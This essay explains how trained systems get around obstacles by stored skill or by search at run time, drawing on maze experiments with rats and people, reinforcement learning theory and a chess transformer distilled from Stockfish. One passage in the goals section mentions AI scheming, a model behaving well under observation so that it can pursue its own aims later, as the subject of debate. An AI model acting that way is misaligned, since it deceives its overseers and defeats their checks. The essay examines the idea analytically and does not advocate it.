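# Stored skill or search at run time: how trained systems get around new obstacles, and whether doing so shows a goal

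## Stored skill and search at the moment of acting

An animal, person or machine on its way to some outcome will sometimes meet an obstacle. It can get past the obstacle by online search, which means generating possible courses of action when it needs to act and comparing their predicted results. Or it can rely on amortized competence, which is skill built up through computation during training, so that finding a good action now takes only a short, fixed computation. Many systems combine the two. The distinction developed in statistics and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from reward, and it is now part of a dispute about which artificial systems have goals.

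A robot carries parcels down a corridor from a loading bay to a shelf, and a crate blocks the corridor. If the robot's controller holds a map of the building, it can mark the corridor as closed, trace the remaining routes, add up their lengths and send the robot along the shortest, which begins with a left turn. The controller could instead be a neural network trained on millions of other floor plans with crates in random places. Given a picture of this floor, the network performs a fixed series of multiplications and additions and outputs "turn left" without listing any routes. Someone standing in the corridor would see the same left turn with either controller.

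### What the two controllers contain

Both controllers have a policy, a rule that maps a system's observations to its next action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as π(a | h, g), the probability of taking action a given the history h of observations and actions so far and the task g. The map-reading controller fits this definition even though it searches, because every situation leads it to some action. Its policy just takes longer to compute. A policy network is a neural network that serves as the rule.

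A value is an estimate of how well things will go from a given situation. In the warehouse, it might be minus the number of steps left to the shelf. A robot with the right value for every square doesn't need to trace routes, because it can just step onto the neighbouring square with the highest value. But a robot that learned its values while the corridor was open will keep driving into the crate until it learns new ones.

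*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) describes depth-first search on a network of points joined by one-way links. From the current point, the algorithm moves to an unvisited neighbour, marks it as visited, and continues from there. When no unvisited neighbour remains, it backs up to the previous point and tries another branch. It stops when it reaches the target or has tried every reachable branch. Look-ahead requires less than search. A system looks ahead if it computes future steps along at least one line of action, but it searches only if it compares several lines. An experiment can therefore establish look-ahead without establishing search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) does this by testing a single line of play, which leaves open whether the network searches.

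A system that searches needs a world model, which is information inside the system that it can use to predict the results of actions. The map is one example. Zhu calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous", since researchers also apply it to video generators and learned simulators. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines it narrowly as an approximation, with bounded error, of the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

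It would be natural to assume that only the map-reading robot has such a thing. Richens and colleagues proved otherwise for a large class of policies. Their agent takes a goal as input, and the goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or choices between such sequences. On every one of these goals the agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. Its policy then fixes an estimate of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

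$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a door that opens half the time, a perfect agent (δ = 0) on goals up to 51 steps deep gives an estimate of P within 0.1 of the truth. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent gives an estimate within about 0.14. In the proof, the agent is given a goal that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways, and its choice is recorded. Because the agent is competent, its choice is evidence of which way the best possible agent in that environment would be more likely to succeed, and a series of such choices yields the estimate of P. The theorem assumes a finite, unchanging and fully observed environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to less general agents.

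The result shows that an outsider could work out the layout of the building from a full record of what the robot would do under every instruction. It does not show that the robot predicts anything as it moves, so a competent policy network may well contain a world model in this sense and still never search with it. Richens and colleagues also show that nobody can extract any useful bound on the probabilities from an agent skilled only at goals it must reach on its next step.

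Stored skill can also guide search, and search can be used to train stored skill. In Monte Carlo tree search, a program builds a tree of possible moves and visits the promising ones more often. The version made famous by AlphaZero, a program for chess, Go and shogi, uses a neural network for its first estimate of which moves are promising. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) notes that the network alone is fast but never checks its estimate, while the tree search uses a limited number of simulated futures to improve it. Distillation trains a network to reproduce the outputs of a slower process, which can be a search algorithm or another network. Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Distillation*, used networks that played Atari games to train much smaller networks to play at the same level. In the warehouse, an engineer could run the map-reading controller on a million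 floor plans, record its first move on each, and train the policy network to reproduce those moves.

### Direct and amortized optimization

Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, sorted reinforcement learning algorithms by this difference. Iterative methods solve a new problem for each situation, while amortised methods learn one function that covers all situations. They classed planning algorithms mostly as iterative, and model-free methods, in which the agent is given no model of its environment and no planning procedure, as amortised. Beren Millidge later reframed the distinction as direct versus amortized optimization. That version reached a wider audience, partly through a summary by the pseudonymous DragonGod (2023), *Beren's “Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation”*.

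Direct optimization solves for the best answer to one input:

$$a^{*}(x)=\arg\min_{a\in A}\,C(a;x)$$

x is the situation the system faces now, such as this floor with this crate. A is the set of available actions or plans, and a is any one of them. C(a; x) is the cost of choosing a in situation x, for instance the length of the route. "arg min" gives the a with the lowest cost, and the star marks it as the solution.

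Amortized optimization fits one function over a dataset of inputs and solutions:

$$\phi^{*}=\arg\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,a^{*})\sim D}\big[L\big(a^{*},f_{\phi}(x)\big)\big]$$

D is the dataset, in which each input x comes with a good solution a\*. The function f is typically a neural network with adjustable weights φ, and its output for x is the network's answer. L measures how far that answer is from a\*, and E takes the average over the dataset. Training does this minimization, which takes a lot of computation. When the crate appears, the robot only evaluates the trained function on the new x.

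The first formula minimizes over actions and the second over weights. A direct optimizer with more time can examine more plans for the floor in front of it. An amortized optimizer has a small average error on D, which guarantees little about any single floor and nothing about floors unlike those in D. The dataset of solutions is also somewhat idealized, since a robot that learns by trial and reward isn't given any. Amos's *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) allows for this with a second kind of training loss, which scores the network's answers by the cost itself and needs no stored solutions.

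Amos explains that to amortize is to spread out a cost, in this case computation. This can save a lot of time. In one of his examples, a trained network solves a batch of 1,024 statistical problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds.

### A network that searches inside one pass

A feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed number of layers and stops, whereas tree search seems to need loops, branching and memory. This difference might suggest that such a network cannot be a direct optimizer. Readers of Millidge's argument objected that nobody knows what architecture direct optimization requires, and that the space of feed-forward networks is large. A commenter under DragonGod's post added that a learner can acquire a standard search algorithm from data. Another asked how a direct optimizer differs from a mesa-optimizer, the established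 name for a learned model that searches for outputs that score well on some objective.

Experiments have confirmed the objection, at least on a small scale. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to name the next point on a path from a start to a goal. The researchers built the training examples so that shortcuts would not help, then reconstructed the trained network's computation and found that it searched the graph within a single pass. For every point at once, the network stored the set of points reachable from there, and each layer merged these sets into larger ones.

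The search has limited depth, though. A network trained on problems that required up to 12 steps of look-ahead also solved problems that required 13 and 14, but failed beyond that. Larger graphs were harder to learn, and adding parameters did not fix this. Ma and Sojoudi have since proved that for any k of 3 or more, there is a transformer with k layers that looks ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, or 129 steps for ten layers. Their proof that training can find a search procedure covers only the two-layer case.

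These networks don't fit the opposition between stored skill and search, because training gave them a procedure that searches when they act. The everyday use of "amortized" conflates how a system acquired its computation with what that computation does. In what follows, a learned search that runs when the system acts counts as search.

DragonGod suggests treating stored skill and search as ends of a spectrum, and current robot controllers support this. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) starts from a world model trained on video and compares ways of using it to reach a goal given as an image. At the search end, a standard planner tries many action sequences and makes 45,000 one-step predictions per plan. At the stored end, some policies map the present image and the goal image directly to an action. These do worse on tasks with a lot of contact between objects, where demonstrations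 of the same task differ widely. LePlanner falls between the two. It proposes one plan, then three times predicts the outcome and has a trained network correct the plan, making 20 predictions in all. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, LePlanner succeeded in 94% of trials when it replanned after every block of actions and 88% when it replanned after every five. The standard planner succeeded in 34% and 90%, respectively. LePlanner was 3 to 49 times faster, depending on the task, a much smaller saving than the reduction in predictions.

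Whether LePlanner searches is debatable, because it looks ahead and revises but never chooses among competing plans. *LeFlow* (2026) is a clearer case of search, though a shallow one. It uses stored skill, in the form of a trained network, to generate a batch of candidate plans, then runs each through the world model once and ranks them.

### Four grades of novelty

If the two kinds of system can make the same left turn, we can look for a difference in how they handle obstacles that are new to them. *World Models* (2026), a survey, makes the usual claim that search uses more computing but adapts better to situations outside the training data. How far that holds depends on what is new, and a maze can be new in four ways.

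| Grade of novelty | Maze example | What a searching system needs |
|---|---|---|
| New arrangement of familiar parts | A maze of the usual size, with the walls in a layout the system never met | Its ordinary computing time |
| Parts outside the trained range | A maze of 30 by 30 squares, after training on mazes up to 10 by 10 | More computing time |
| Changed rule or connection | A door that now opens from one side only, or a tunnel between distant squares | A corrected world model |
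| Changed end | The same maze, but the place to reach is now a lamp in the corner and no longer the exit | A corrected end |

The last column assumes that the search uses an accurate model. If a robot's map still shows the corridor as open, even a faultless search will lead it into the crate.

Stored skill should do best on new arrangements, because training on millions of floor plans prepares it for them. Parts outside the trained range are harder, and how well a network handles them depends partly on its architecture. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), networks trained on small mazes had to solve large ones. Recurrent networks, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly, did better than feed-forward networks of equal depth, and improved further when run for more rounds. Mazes can fall outside the trained range in several ways. Earlier studies had varied only size, but *On Logical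 Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) also varied the number of loops and whether the starting square had exactly one open neighbour. Success on larger mazes therefore doesn't show whether a network can handle loops.

The grade depends on the training as much as on the maze. A crate in the corridor is a new arrangement for a robot that trained among random crates, but a changed connection for one that trained in a single building that never changed. Similarly, a new destination is a changed end for a network that only ever went to one shelf, but close to routine for one that received a different shelf number on every trip.

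### Search, represented ends and goals

When a robot finds its way around the crate, we can say that it searches, that it represents the outcome it is heading for, or that it has a goal. People easily go from one of these claims to the next, although the evidence for each is different.

Whether the robot searches depends on what it computes. Evidence of search would be internal states that represent several possible courses of action and their results, and that affect what the robot does.

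A represented end is an internal state that stands for the outcome sought and guides action, so that changing the state changes where the behaviour leads. One test is to alter the state that seems to stand for shelf 7 and see whether the robot now goes to shelf 9. A system can pass this test without searching. The single-pass policies that Bansal and colleagues compared with their own controller take an encoding of the goal image as input, and a different encoding produces different actions. A network trained on trips to one shelf might fail the test even if it reaches that shelf reliably, because information about the destination may be spread across thousands of learned responses, with no single state standing for it.

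Whether the robot has a goal is harder to settle by looking inside it, because people disagree about what would count as having one. Goal realists hold that a goal is a distinct thing inside a system that drives its behaviour, while goal reductionists hold that talk of goals only summarizes patterns of behaviour. Two people could agree on every fact about the robot's search and the end it represents, and still disagree about whether it has a goal.

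The answer matters for arguments about AI scheming, the possibility that a model would behave well under observation in order to pursue its own aims later. Those arguments assume that the model has goals. One proposed sign of a goal is flexible pursuit, which means reaching the same end by new means whenever the old ones fail. If stored skill can produce that behaviour without any search, then flexible pursuit is weaker evidence of a goal than it seems, or it is evidence of something else, such as training broad enough to have covered the obstacle in advance.

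## Rats and people whose usual route is closed

A rat that gets around a closed passage may have compared the remaining routes, or it may already have learned what to do when that passage is closed. Psychologists faced the problem of telling these apart long before anyone trained a policy network. In 1930 Tolman and Honzik ran a maze experiment that seemed to do so.

### Detours and shortcuts

Three alleys of different lengths led from the start to the food. Path 2 joined Path 1, the shortest, partway along, so the two shared their last stretch. Path 3 was the longest and stayed separate. Once the rats knew all three, they took Path 2 when a block stood near the start of Path 1. But when the block stood in the shared stretch, they went directly to Path 3, the only alley still open.

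A rat that had only learned to prefer Path 1, then Path 2, then Path 3 would have tried Path 2. Skipping it seems to require knowing that one block had closed both Path 1 and Path 2. *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* describes a simulated rat that learns how the alleys of the same maze connect and uses those connections to plan its route. Planning is therefore a possible explanation of what the real rats did, though not the only one.

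Critics have suggested that a rat might instead keep track of its own turns and distances, and so know roughly where the food lies, or steer by a landmark visible from the choice point. Bennett argued in 1996 that an experimenter has to rule out both before crediting the animal with a map. Ciancia had warned in 1991 that flaws in the method of the 1930 experiment limited what Tolman could conclude from it.

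A later and more famous experiment has been harder to replicate. In 1946 Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained rats to reach food by a winding route, then blocked the route and offered 18 straight paths that fanned out from a central table. Of 53 rats, 19 chose the path that led almost straight to where the food had been. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviewed 47 experiments of this kind, including the original, and found that animals took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of them. In 32% the animals favoured paths next to the old route, and in 26% they had no preference.

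The original experiment had serious weaknesses. The only light in the room was a lamp behind the food. The experimenters excluded the six leftmost paths from the scoring, apparently after the fact, and if a rat chose one of them, they counted its next choice instead. They also scored a choice only when a rat ran to the end of a path, by which time every rat had tentatively explored several. Still, Duvelle and Grieves don't think these flaws, even together, explain why later results differ. People did no better than rats in Wilson and Wilson's (2018) *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, which used a virtual copy of the maze. Without a distinctive cue near the goal, the volunteers did not choose the direct path.

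These failures have limited relevance to the 1930 result, because the shortcut requires a rat to work out a direction across ground it has never crossed, while the detour only requires it to know which familiar alleys join.

### Spoiling the food

Outcome devaluation changes what the animal wants and leaves every connection alone, whereas closing an alley changes a connection. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets and also gave them another food that did not depend on pressing. They then made the rats ill after they ate one of the two foods. When the rats later had the lever again, pressing it produced nothing.

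The test only works without pellets, because a rat that tasted them could learn that pressing was no longer worthwhile. Without them, a rat that had only stored a tendency to press should press as much as before. But the rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less than those that had come to dislike the other food. They must have combined two things they had learned separately, that the lever gives pellets and that pellets are now bad.

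Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed if it adjusts in this way to the current value of its outcome, and a habit if it doesn't. Philosophers have since used this test in arguing about what it takes to have a goal. The same lever press can be either, depending on the training. Devaluation tends to reduce pressing a lot when each press has a fixed chance of producing a reward, so that pressing faster brings more rewards. It tends to have less effect when the next reward becomes available only after an unpredictable wait, because extra presses then bring few extra rewards. Very long training also makes habit more likely.

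*Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (Piray and Daw, 2021) describes a maze version of the test. Rats first foraged freely in a maze with food in two end-boxes, then received shocks in one of the boxes. On their next run they avoided the path to that box, although they had not walked it since the shocks.

Passing a devaluation test is evidence that an animal represents the outcome of its action, but only weak evidence that it searches, because it can pass by looking up where the action leads and checking the current value of that place.

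### One corridor and three kinds of learner

At least three mechanisms from reinforcement learning could explain these results, and a small example shows where each one fails. An animal starting at S can reach the goal G through A, or through B and then C. From A it can also turn back to S. Entering G gives a reward of 1, and the discount γ is 0.9, so a reward one step later is worth 0.9 times as much.

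Q-learning caches values. For each situation s and action a, it stores a number Q(s, a), the total discounted reward to expect from taking a and acting well afterwards. After each step, which yields reward r and leads to situation s′, it updates the number:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big]$$

The step size α is 0.1 here. After long training, going from S to A has a value of 0.9 and going from S to B a value of 0.81. At A, continuing to G has a value of 1 and turning back a value of 0.81.

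When the link from A to G is closed, a push at the barrier earns nothing and leaves the animal at A, where pushing still has the highest value. Each failed push therefore changes that value from Q to Q + 0.1(0.9Q − Q), which is 0.99Q. After 20 failed pushes the value is 0.818, and after 21 it is 0.8097, just below the value of turning back, so the animal returns to S. But the stored value of going from S to A is still 0.9, because the failed pushes haven't changed it, and the animal goes straight back into the blocked arm. If it always takes the action with the highest value, it re-enters that arm seven times before it tries B.

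Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced a different thing to store, now known as the successor representation. It predicts which places the animal will visit and keeps that prediction apart from what the places are worth. Let T hold the probabilities of moving from each place to each other place under the current policy, and let R list the rewards of the places. The values V are the rewards now, plus the discounted rewards one step later, and so on. As *Reward Bases* derives it, the rewards can be taken outside the sum:

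$$V=R+\gamma TR+\gamma^2T^2R+\dots=(I+\gamma T+\gamma^2T^2+\dots)R=MR$$

Here I is the identity matrix, and the sum in brackets equals (I − γT)⁻¹, so M = (I − γT)⁻¹. Each entry of M is the discounted number of visits to expect. For an animal trained to go from S through A, the matrix is:

| Starting from | S | A | B | C | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
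| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a reward of 1 at G, A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 0.81, so the animal goes to A. If the food moves from G to C and the animal learns this, R changes but M does not, and one multiplication gives A a value of 0 and B a value of 0.9. The animal turns towards B on its next run. A Q-learner would have to take the old route several times without finding food before it switched to B.

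If the link from A to G closes instead, the successor map doesn't help at first. The 0.9 in row A is now wrong, but the rewards haven't changed, so the animal multiplies the same numbers and still enters A. It then has to correct M, usually through slow updates from experience, much like those in Q-learning. How people make such updates is still an open question. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, used reaction times to compare candidate learning rules, because most earlier work had assumed one.

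A planner stores only the individual links and the rewards. If it is given the information that a link is closed, it deletes that link, finds that S–B–C–G is the only route left, and goes to B at once. Without that information, it goes to A, meets the barrier once, and then replans. The drawback is that it must compute its route when it acts. Ten two-way choices in a row give 1,024 possible routes, and each further choice doubles the number.

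### Changed rewards and changed connections

In the corridor, a Q-learner that never revisits the start should fail to adjust its first choice, whether the rewards or the connections change. A planner that has learned of the change should adjust in both cases. A learner with a successor map should adjust only when the rewards change. Momennejad and colleagues tested people for this pattern in 2017.

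In their first experiment, 58 people each played 20 games. They watched pictures appear in two sequences of three, each ending in a reward, and learned which starting picture led to the larger reward. Next they saw only the later pictures. In some games the two rewards had swapped places, and in others the links between the middle and last pictures had, which had the same effect on what each starting picture was worth. In control games nothing changed. Finally the participants rated the starting pictures again, without having seen either since the change.

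People shifted their preferences more after the rewards changed than after the links changed (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01). But they still shifted far more after the links changed than in the control games (t(57) = 9.05, p < 0.001), which a pure successor map does not predict. They also took longest to answer after the links changed. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people either combine a successor map with some planning or correct the map by replaying memories offline. The slower answers are consistent with extra planning but don't rule out replay.

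The second experiment, an online game about rooms in a castle, addressed the possibility that links are simply harder to relearn than rewards. Of the 115 people recruited, 27 failed to learn the first phase and were excluded. From the first room, players chose between two middle rooms, each with doors to final rooms that held rewards. In one condition, a large new reward appeared in a final room that players had learned to avoid. Only a reward had changed, but a successor map still fails here, because it predicts that the middle room next to it leads where the player used to go.

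Players did find this case harder. In the study's logistic regression, the odds that a player switched to the better first choice after an ordinary change of rewards were about 1.9 times the odds in this case and about 2.2 times the odds after a change of links. Difficulty in learning new links can't explain the 1.9-fold gap.

In *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) looked for such a pattern in free movement through a maze, where it is harder to see. They built a square arena from 100 removable floor sections, with a hidden goal in a fixed place, and removed sections to make gaps. Nine rats ran in a real arena and 18 people in a virtual one. Both groups went through 25 layouts, with ten trials on each. Simulated learners of the three kinds faced the same layouts.

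When a gap blocked the learned route, the learner with cached values tended to stay in the same region and often failed if the new route first led away from the goal. The learner with a successor map made similar mistakes at first but avoided dead ends after a few trials. Planners did best overall, though they had to explore a new layout before their model of it was useful.

De Cothi and colleagues then asked which learner's values best predicted each real move. The successor map predicted best on 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials, and cached values gave the worst fit overall. Human paths also had features of planning. I don't think this proves that rats store such a matrix, because the study compared only three learners and did not test a mixture of them. But it is evidence against two simpler accounts, that rats rely on habit alone and that they search afresh each time.

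### Storing most of the work

Piray and Daw's linear reinforcement learning removes much of the successor map's weakness. Their learner has a default policy, for instance choosing at random at every junction, and pays a cost for departing from it. The cost is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. With this cost included, the best values follow from a linear equation:

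$$e^{v/\lambda}=D\,P\,e^{r/\lambda},\qquad D=\big(\mathrm{diag}(e^{-r_N/\lambda})-T_N\big)^{-1}$$

The vector v holds the values of ordinary places, and r holds the rewards at the possible goals. P gives the default probabilities of stepping from each place directly into each goal, and T_N gives the default probabilities of stepping between ordinary places. The rewards at ordinary places, r_N, are usually a small penalty per step. The matrix D, which Piray and Daw call the default representation, is the stored part.

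D resembles M, but M predicts where the animal's current policy will take it, so M becomes outdated when a new goal requires a new policy. D depends on the default policy, which can stay the same when the goal changes. The values computed from D are still close to those of the best policy if λ is small. In a simulated 10-by-10 maze, Piray and Daw computed D once and used it, with small algebraic adjustments for each new goal, to find the shortest path between every pair of squares.

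A barrier does make D wrong, but the repair is cheap. Closing the link from A to G changes the exits of a single place. Let d be the change in that place's row of the matrix inside the brackets, before inversion, and m the column of the old D for the same place. Then

$$D_{\text{new}}=D_{\text{old}}-\frac{m\,d\,D_{\text{old}}}{1+d\,m}$$

This update avoids inverting the whole matrix again. The correction grows with the number of places whose exits the wall changes. In a simulation of Tolman's detour task, the learner made one such update and took the open path.

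The learner has to find out about the barrier, and it does some computing at that point, but it never lists routes or simulates one step by step. A rat that goes directly to Path 3 might be doing something similar, so the detour result is good evidence that the rat knows how the alleys connect but much weaker evidence that it searches.

Under this scheme, habit is also a matter of degree. If the default policy slowly drifts towards what the learner usually does, long practice biases later choices without fully determining them. Piray and Daw trained a simulated learner for 1,000 episodes to reach a goal in one of four rooms. It then did better than a learner with an untrained default when the goal moved within that room, but worse when the goal moved to a different room, because it tended to enter the old room first.

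Linear reinforcement learning makes a different kind of error when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose one choice leads to a gamble that pays 10 or −10 with equal probability, and another leads to a higher average payoff. Linear reinforcement learning picks the gamble because it plans as though it could make the gamble pay 10. Piray and Daw predict that people will either make more mistakes on such problems or take longer over them while they fall back on planning that takes more computation. They knew of no experiment that had tested this.

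## A chess network that plays without search

Piray and Daw's learner can store most of its planning because its mazes are small. Chess has far too many positions for that, and almost every game soon reaches one that no player has seen before. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a chess program's search a network could store. They distilled Stockfish 16, which chooses moves by searching huge numbers of continuations, into a transformer and gave the transformer no search procedure.

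### How the network learned from Stockfish

To build a dataset called ChessBench, Ruoss and colleagues downloaded 10 million games from the chess website Lichess and collected about 530 million different positions from them. For every legal move in every position, they gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to estimate the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, known as action-values, and would have taken a single machine about 24 years.

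Stockfish gives its scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues turned a score c into a win percentage with a standard formula:

$$\text{win\%}=\frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}}$$

The label for a one-pawn lead was 59%. When Stockfish found a forced checkmate, it gave no centipawn score, and the label was 100% however many moves the mate would take.

The researchers divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict, from a position s and a move a, which bin Stockfish's estimate falls into. Training minimized the loss

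$$-\sum_{k=1}^{128} q_k\,\log P_\theta(z_k\mid s,a)$$

where P_θ(z_k | s, a) is the probability that the network with weights θ assigns to bin k. The target q_k is spread over the correct bin and its close neighbours, so a near miss costs less than a wild one.

To play, the program applies this rule:

$$\hat a(s)=\arg\max_{a\in A(s)}\;\sum_{k=1}^{128} z_k\,P_\theta(z_k\mid s,a)$$

A(s) is the set of legal moves and z_k is the win percentage that bin k stands for, so the sum is the network's average estimate of the chance of winning after move a. A typical position has about 30 legal moves. The program runs the network once for each and plays the move with the highest estimate. It doesn't generate the opponent's replies, so the trained weights have to account for anything that matters beyond that first move. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes scoring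 every legal move this way as emulating a search of depth one.

### Playing strength with and without search

Chess strength is usually measured by Elo rating, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. A player rated 400 points higher should score about 91%, counting a draw as half a win. Ratings earned against different groups of opponents are not comparable, so Ruoss and colleagues ran their own tournament, which included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles as AlphaZero.

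| Player | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| 270M transformer | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | – | 2711 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2858 |
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 2470 |

For Leela and AlphaZero, the first number is for the policy network alone, which picks a move in one pass, and the second is for the same program with 400 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search. Search adds 566 points to Leela, enough to score about 96% against its policy network alone. A fairer comparison with the transformer uses each program's value estimate to score the position after each legal move. Leela then reaches 2418 without search, and AlphaZero reaches 1992.

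The transformer also played fast "blitz" games on Lichess. It reached a rating of 2895, grandmaster level on that site, in 174 games against people, but only 2299 in 228 games almost entirely against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap. Programs don't resign lost positions, as people often do. The two groups of opponents rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. The network also makes occasional tactical blunders, which programs are more likely to exploit.

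The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, where solving a puzzle requires finding every move of the solution. AlphaZero with search solved 95.6% and Stockfish 99.8%.

The network can't have done this by memorizing whole positions, because only 1.33% of the puzzles started from a position in the training data. The share was 14.7% in a separate set of ordinary games, mostly from the first few moves, where players repeat popular openings. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the network learned to approximate the value estimates that Stockfish gets by searching. But the network could still depend on patterns that are common in normal games and rare elsewhere.

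They also varied the number of layers in a smaller network while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Because the number of layers limits any search within a single pass, a benefit from depth would hint at such a search. Puzzle accuracy was 55% with 2 layers, 41% with 4, 80% with 8, 81% with 16 and 80% with 32. The jump between 4 and 8 layers fits the idea, but the drop from 2 to 4 doesn't, and deeper networks often do better on tasks that involve no search. Examining a network's internal computations gives better evidence, and researchers have done this with a network related to Leela's.

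### Won games that the network failed to finish

The labels caused an odd weakness. They scored every forced mate as 100%, so the network learned to rate mate in three and mate in five equally. A lead of about 13 pawns falls into the same top bin as a forced mate. In one game against a person, a 9-million-parameter version could have forced mate in three with one knight check but played another that forced mate in five.

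Choosing the slower mate does no harm if the player then carries it out. But the network's only input is the current board, with no record of earlier moves. On each turn it again has several moves that look winning, and it may start toward a different mate. Each of these moves keeps the win, but the game goes on, and in a long game small chances of a blunder add up. The network could end up drawing or even losing a game it had almost won. It also can't detect that a position is occurring for the third time, which makes the game a draw.

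Ruoss and colleagues patched both problems for play. If a move would cause a third repetition, the program sets that move's win chance to 50%. If the network's five best moves all score above 99%, the program uses Stockfish to confirm this and then plays whichever of the five Stockfish rates highest. So the version that played on Lichess worked without search only until it was clearly winning.

Training the network on labels that give quicker wins a higher value might have reduced the aimlessness. With the discount of 0.9 from the corridor example, counting only the winner's moves, mate in three would be worth 0.81 and mate in five 0.66, so the network should choose the quicker win. It would still have to distinguish mate in 12 from mate in 13 using only its stored estimates, whereas a search that finds a mate also finds the moves that lead to it, and the program can then play them.

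The weakness also bears on what goal the network could be said to have. Its play is better described as moving to positions with a high estimated chance of winning, which is how it is set up to choose moves, than as trying to give checkmate. Someone who saw it outplay strong opponents would naturally give the second description, and the two predict the same move in most positions, but the network's wandering in won positions counts against the second.

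### Unfamiliar boards and a changed aim

Chess960 is a chess variant that shuffles the starting order of the pieces behind the pawns. The pieces move as usual and only castling needs an adapted rule, so the variant is mostly a new arrangement of familiar pieces. Ruoss and colleagues entered their 9-million-parameter network in Chess960 games against programs on Lichess, and it reached a rating of 1539, compared with 2054 in ordinary chess. Lichess rates the variants separately, so the 515-point gap is only a rough measure of how much worse the network played.

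Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for a cause inside the 270-million-parameter network. They trained simple classifiers to recognize six chess concepts, such as control of the centre, from the network's internal activity on ordinary positions. On Chess960 positions the classifiers were 1 to 12 percentage points less accurate, depending on the concept and the method. Lomasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relies on memorized patterns. But the classifiers were trained on ordinary positions, so the drop could come from them rather than from the network. The test also used only 40 Chess960 positions for each concept.

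Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) ran a more systematic test in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on ChessBench, using only Stockfish's best move in each position. Their network outputs a move in a single pass and can output an illegal one, whereas the network from Ruoss and colleagues scored only legal moves.

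Before training, the researchers removed every board that a player can reach only by promoting a pawn, such as one with three white queens or with two bishops of the same side on squares of the same colour. These boards made up about 0.4% of the data. Such combinations of pieces therefore appeared only in the tests.

| Test boards | What is new | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish's first choice |
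|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game positions | Only the position | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | Only the position | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unseen piece sets | Parts outside the trained range | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with too many pieces of one kind | Parts outside the trained range | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | Parts outside the trained range | 97.6% | 30.6% |
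| Chess960 starting positions | Arrangement of familiar parts | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards crowded with knights | Parts far outside the trained range | 90.2% | 2.0% |

In the puzzles with unseen piece sets, the legality of the network's moves declined much less than their quality. Its only illegal moves were four attempts to move a pinned piece (one that shields its own king from attack), although 342 puzzles had a pinned piece on the board. A network that had only stored whole boards could hardly do this, so this one must have learned how each piece moves in a form that applies to new boards.

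Agreement with Stockfish is a less reliable measure. A puzzle usually has one good move, but an ordinary position may have several, so a move that differs from Stockfish's may not be a mistake. In Chess960 starting positions, Stockfish rates the moves about equally, and Mészáros and colleagues found that the network's move was among Stockfish's ten best 89% of the time. But at most 20 moves are legal there, so a random legal move would be among the ten best at least half the time.

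In 695 of the 959 shuffled starting positions, the network's first move was to advance either the queen's pawn or the pawn beside it by two squares. Both are standard opening moves in ordinary chess. Stockfish chose one of them in 267 positions, and its first moves in the rest varied widely. The network seems to have kept playing its usual opening moves even though the pieces behind the pawns had changed places.

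The knight boards hold 3 to 15 white knights, 2 to 4 white rooks and the two kings. On these boards, the network's move was among Stockfish's ten best only 13.8% of the time. By a rough count, White has some 60 legal moves on a board with a mid-range number of pieces, so choosing one at random would do about as well. The network could still move knights correctly, but it did not usefully favor better moves over worse ones.

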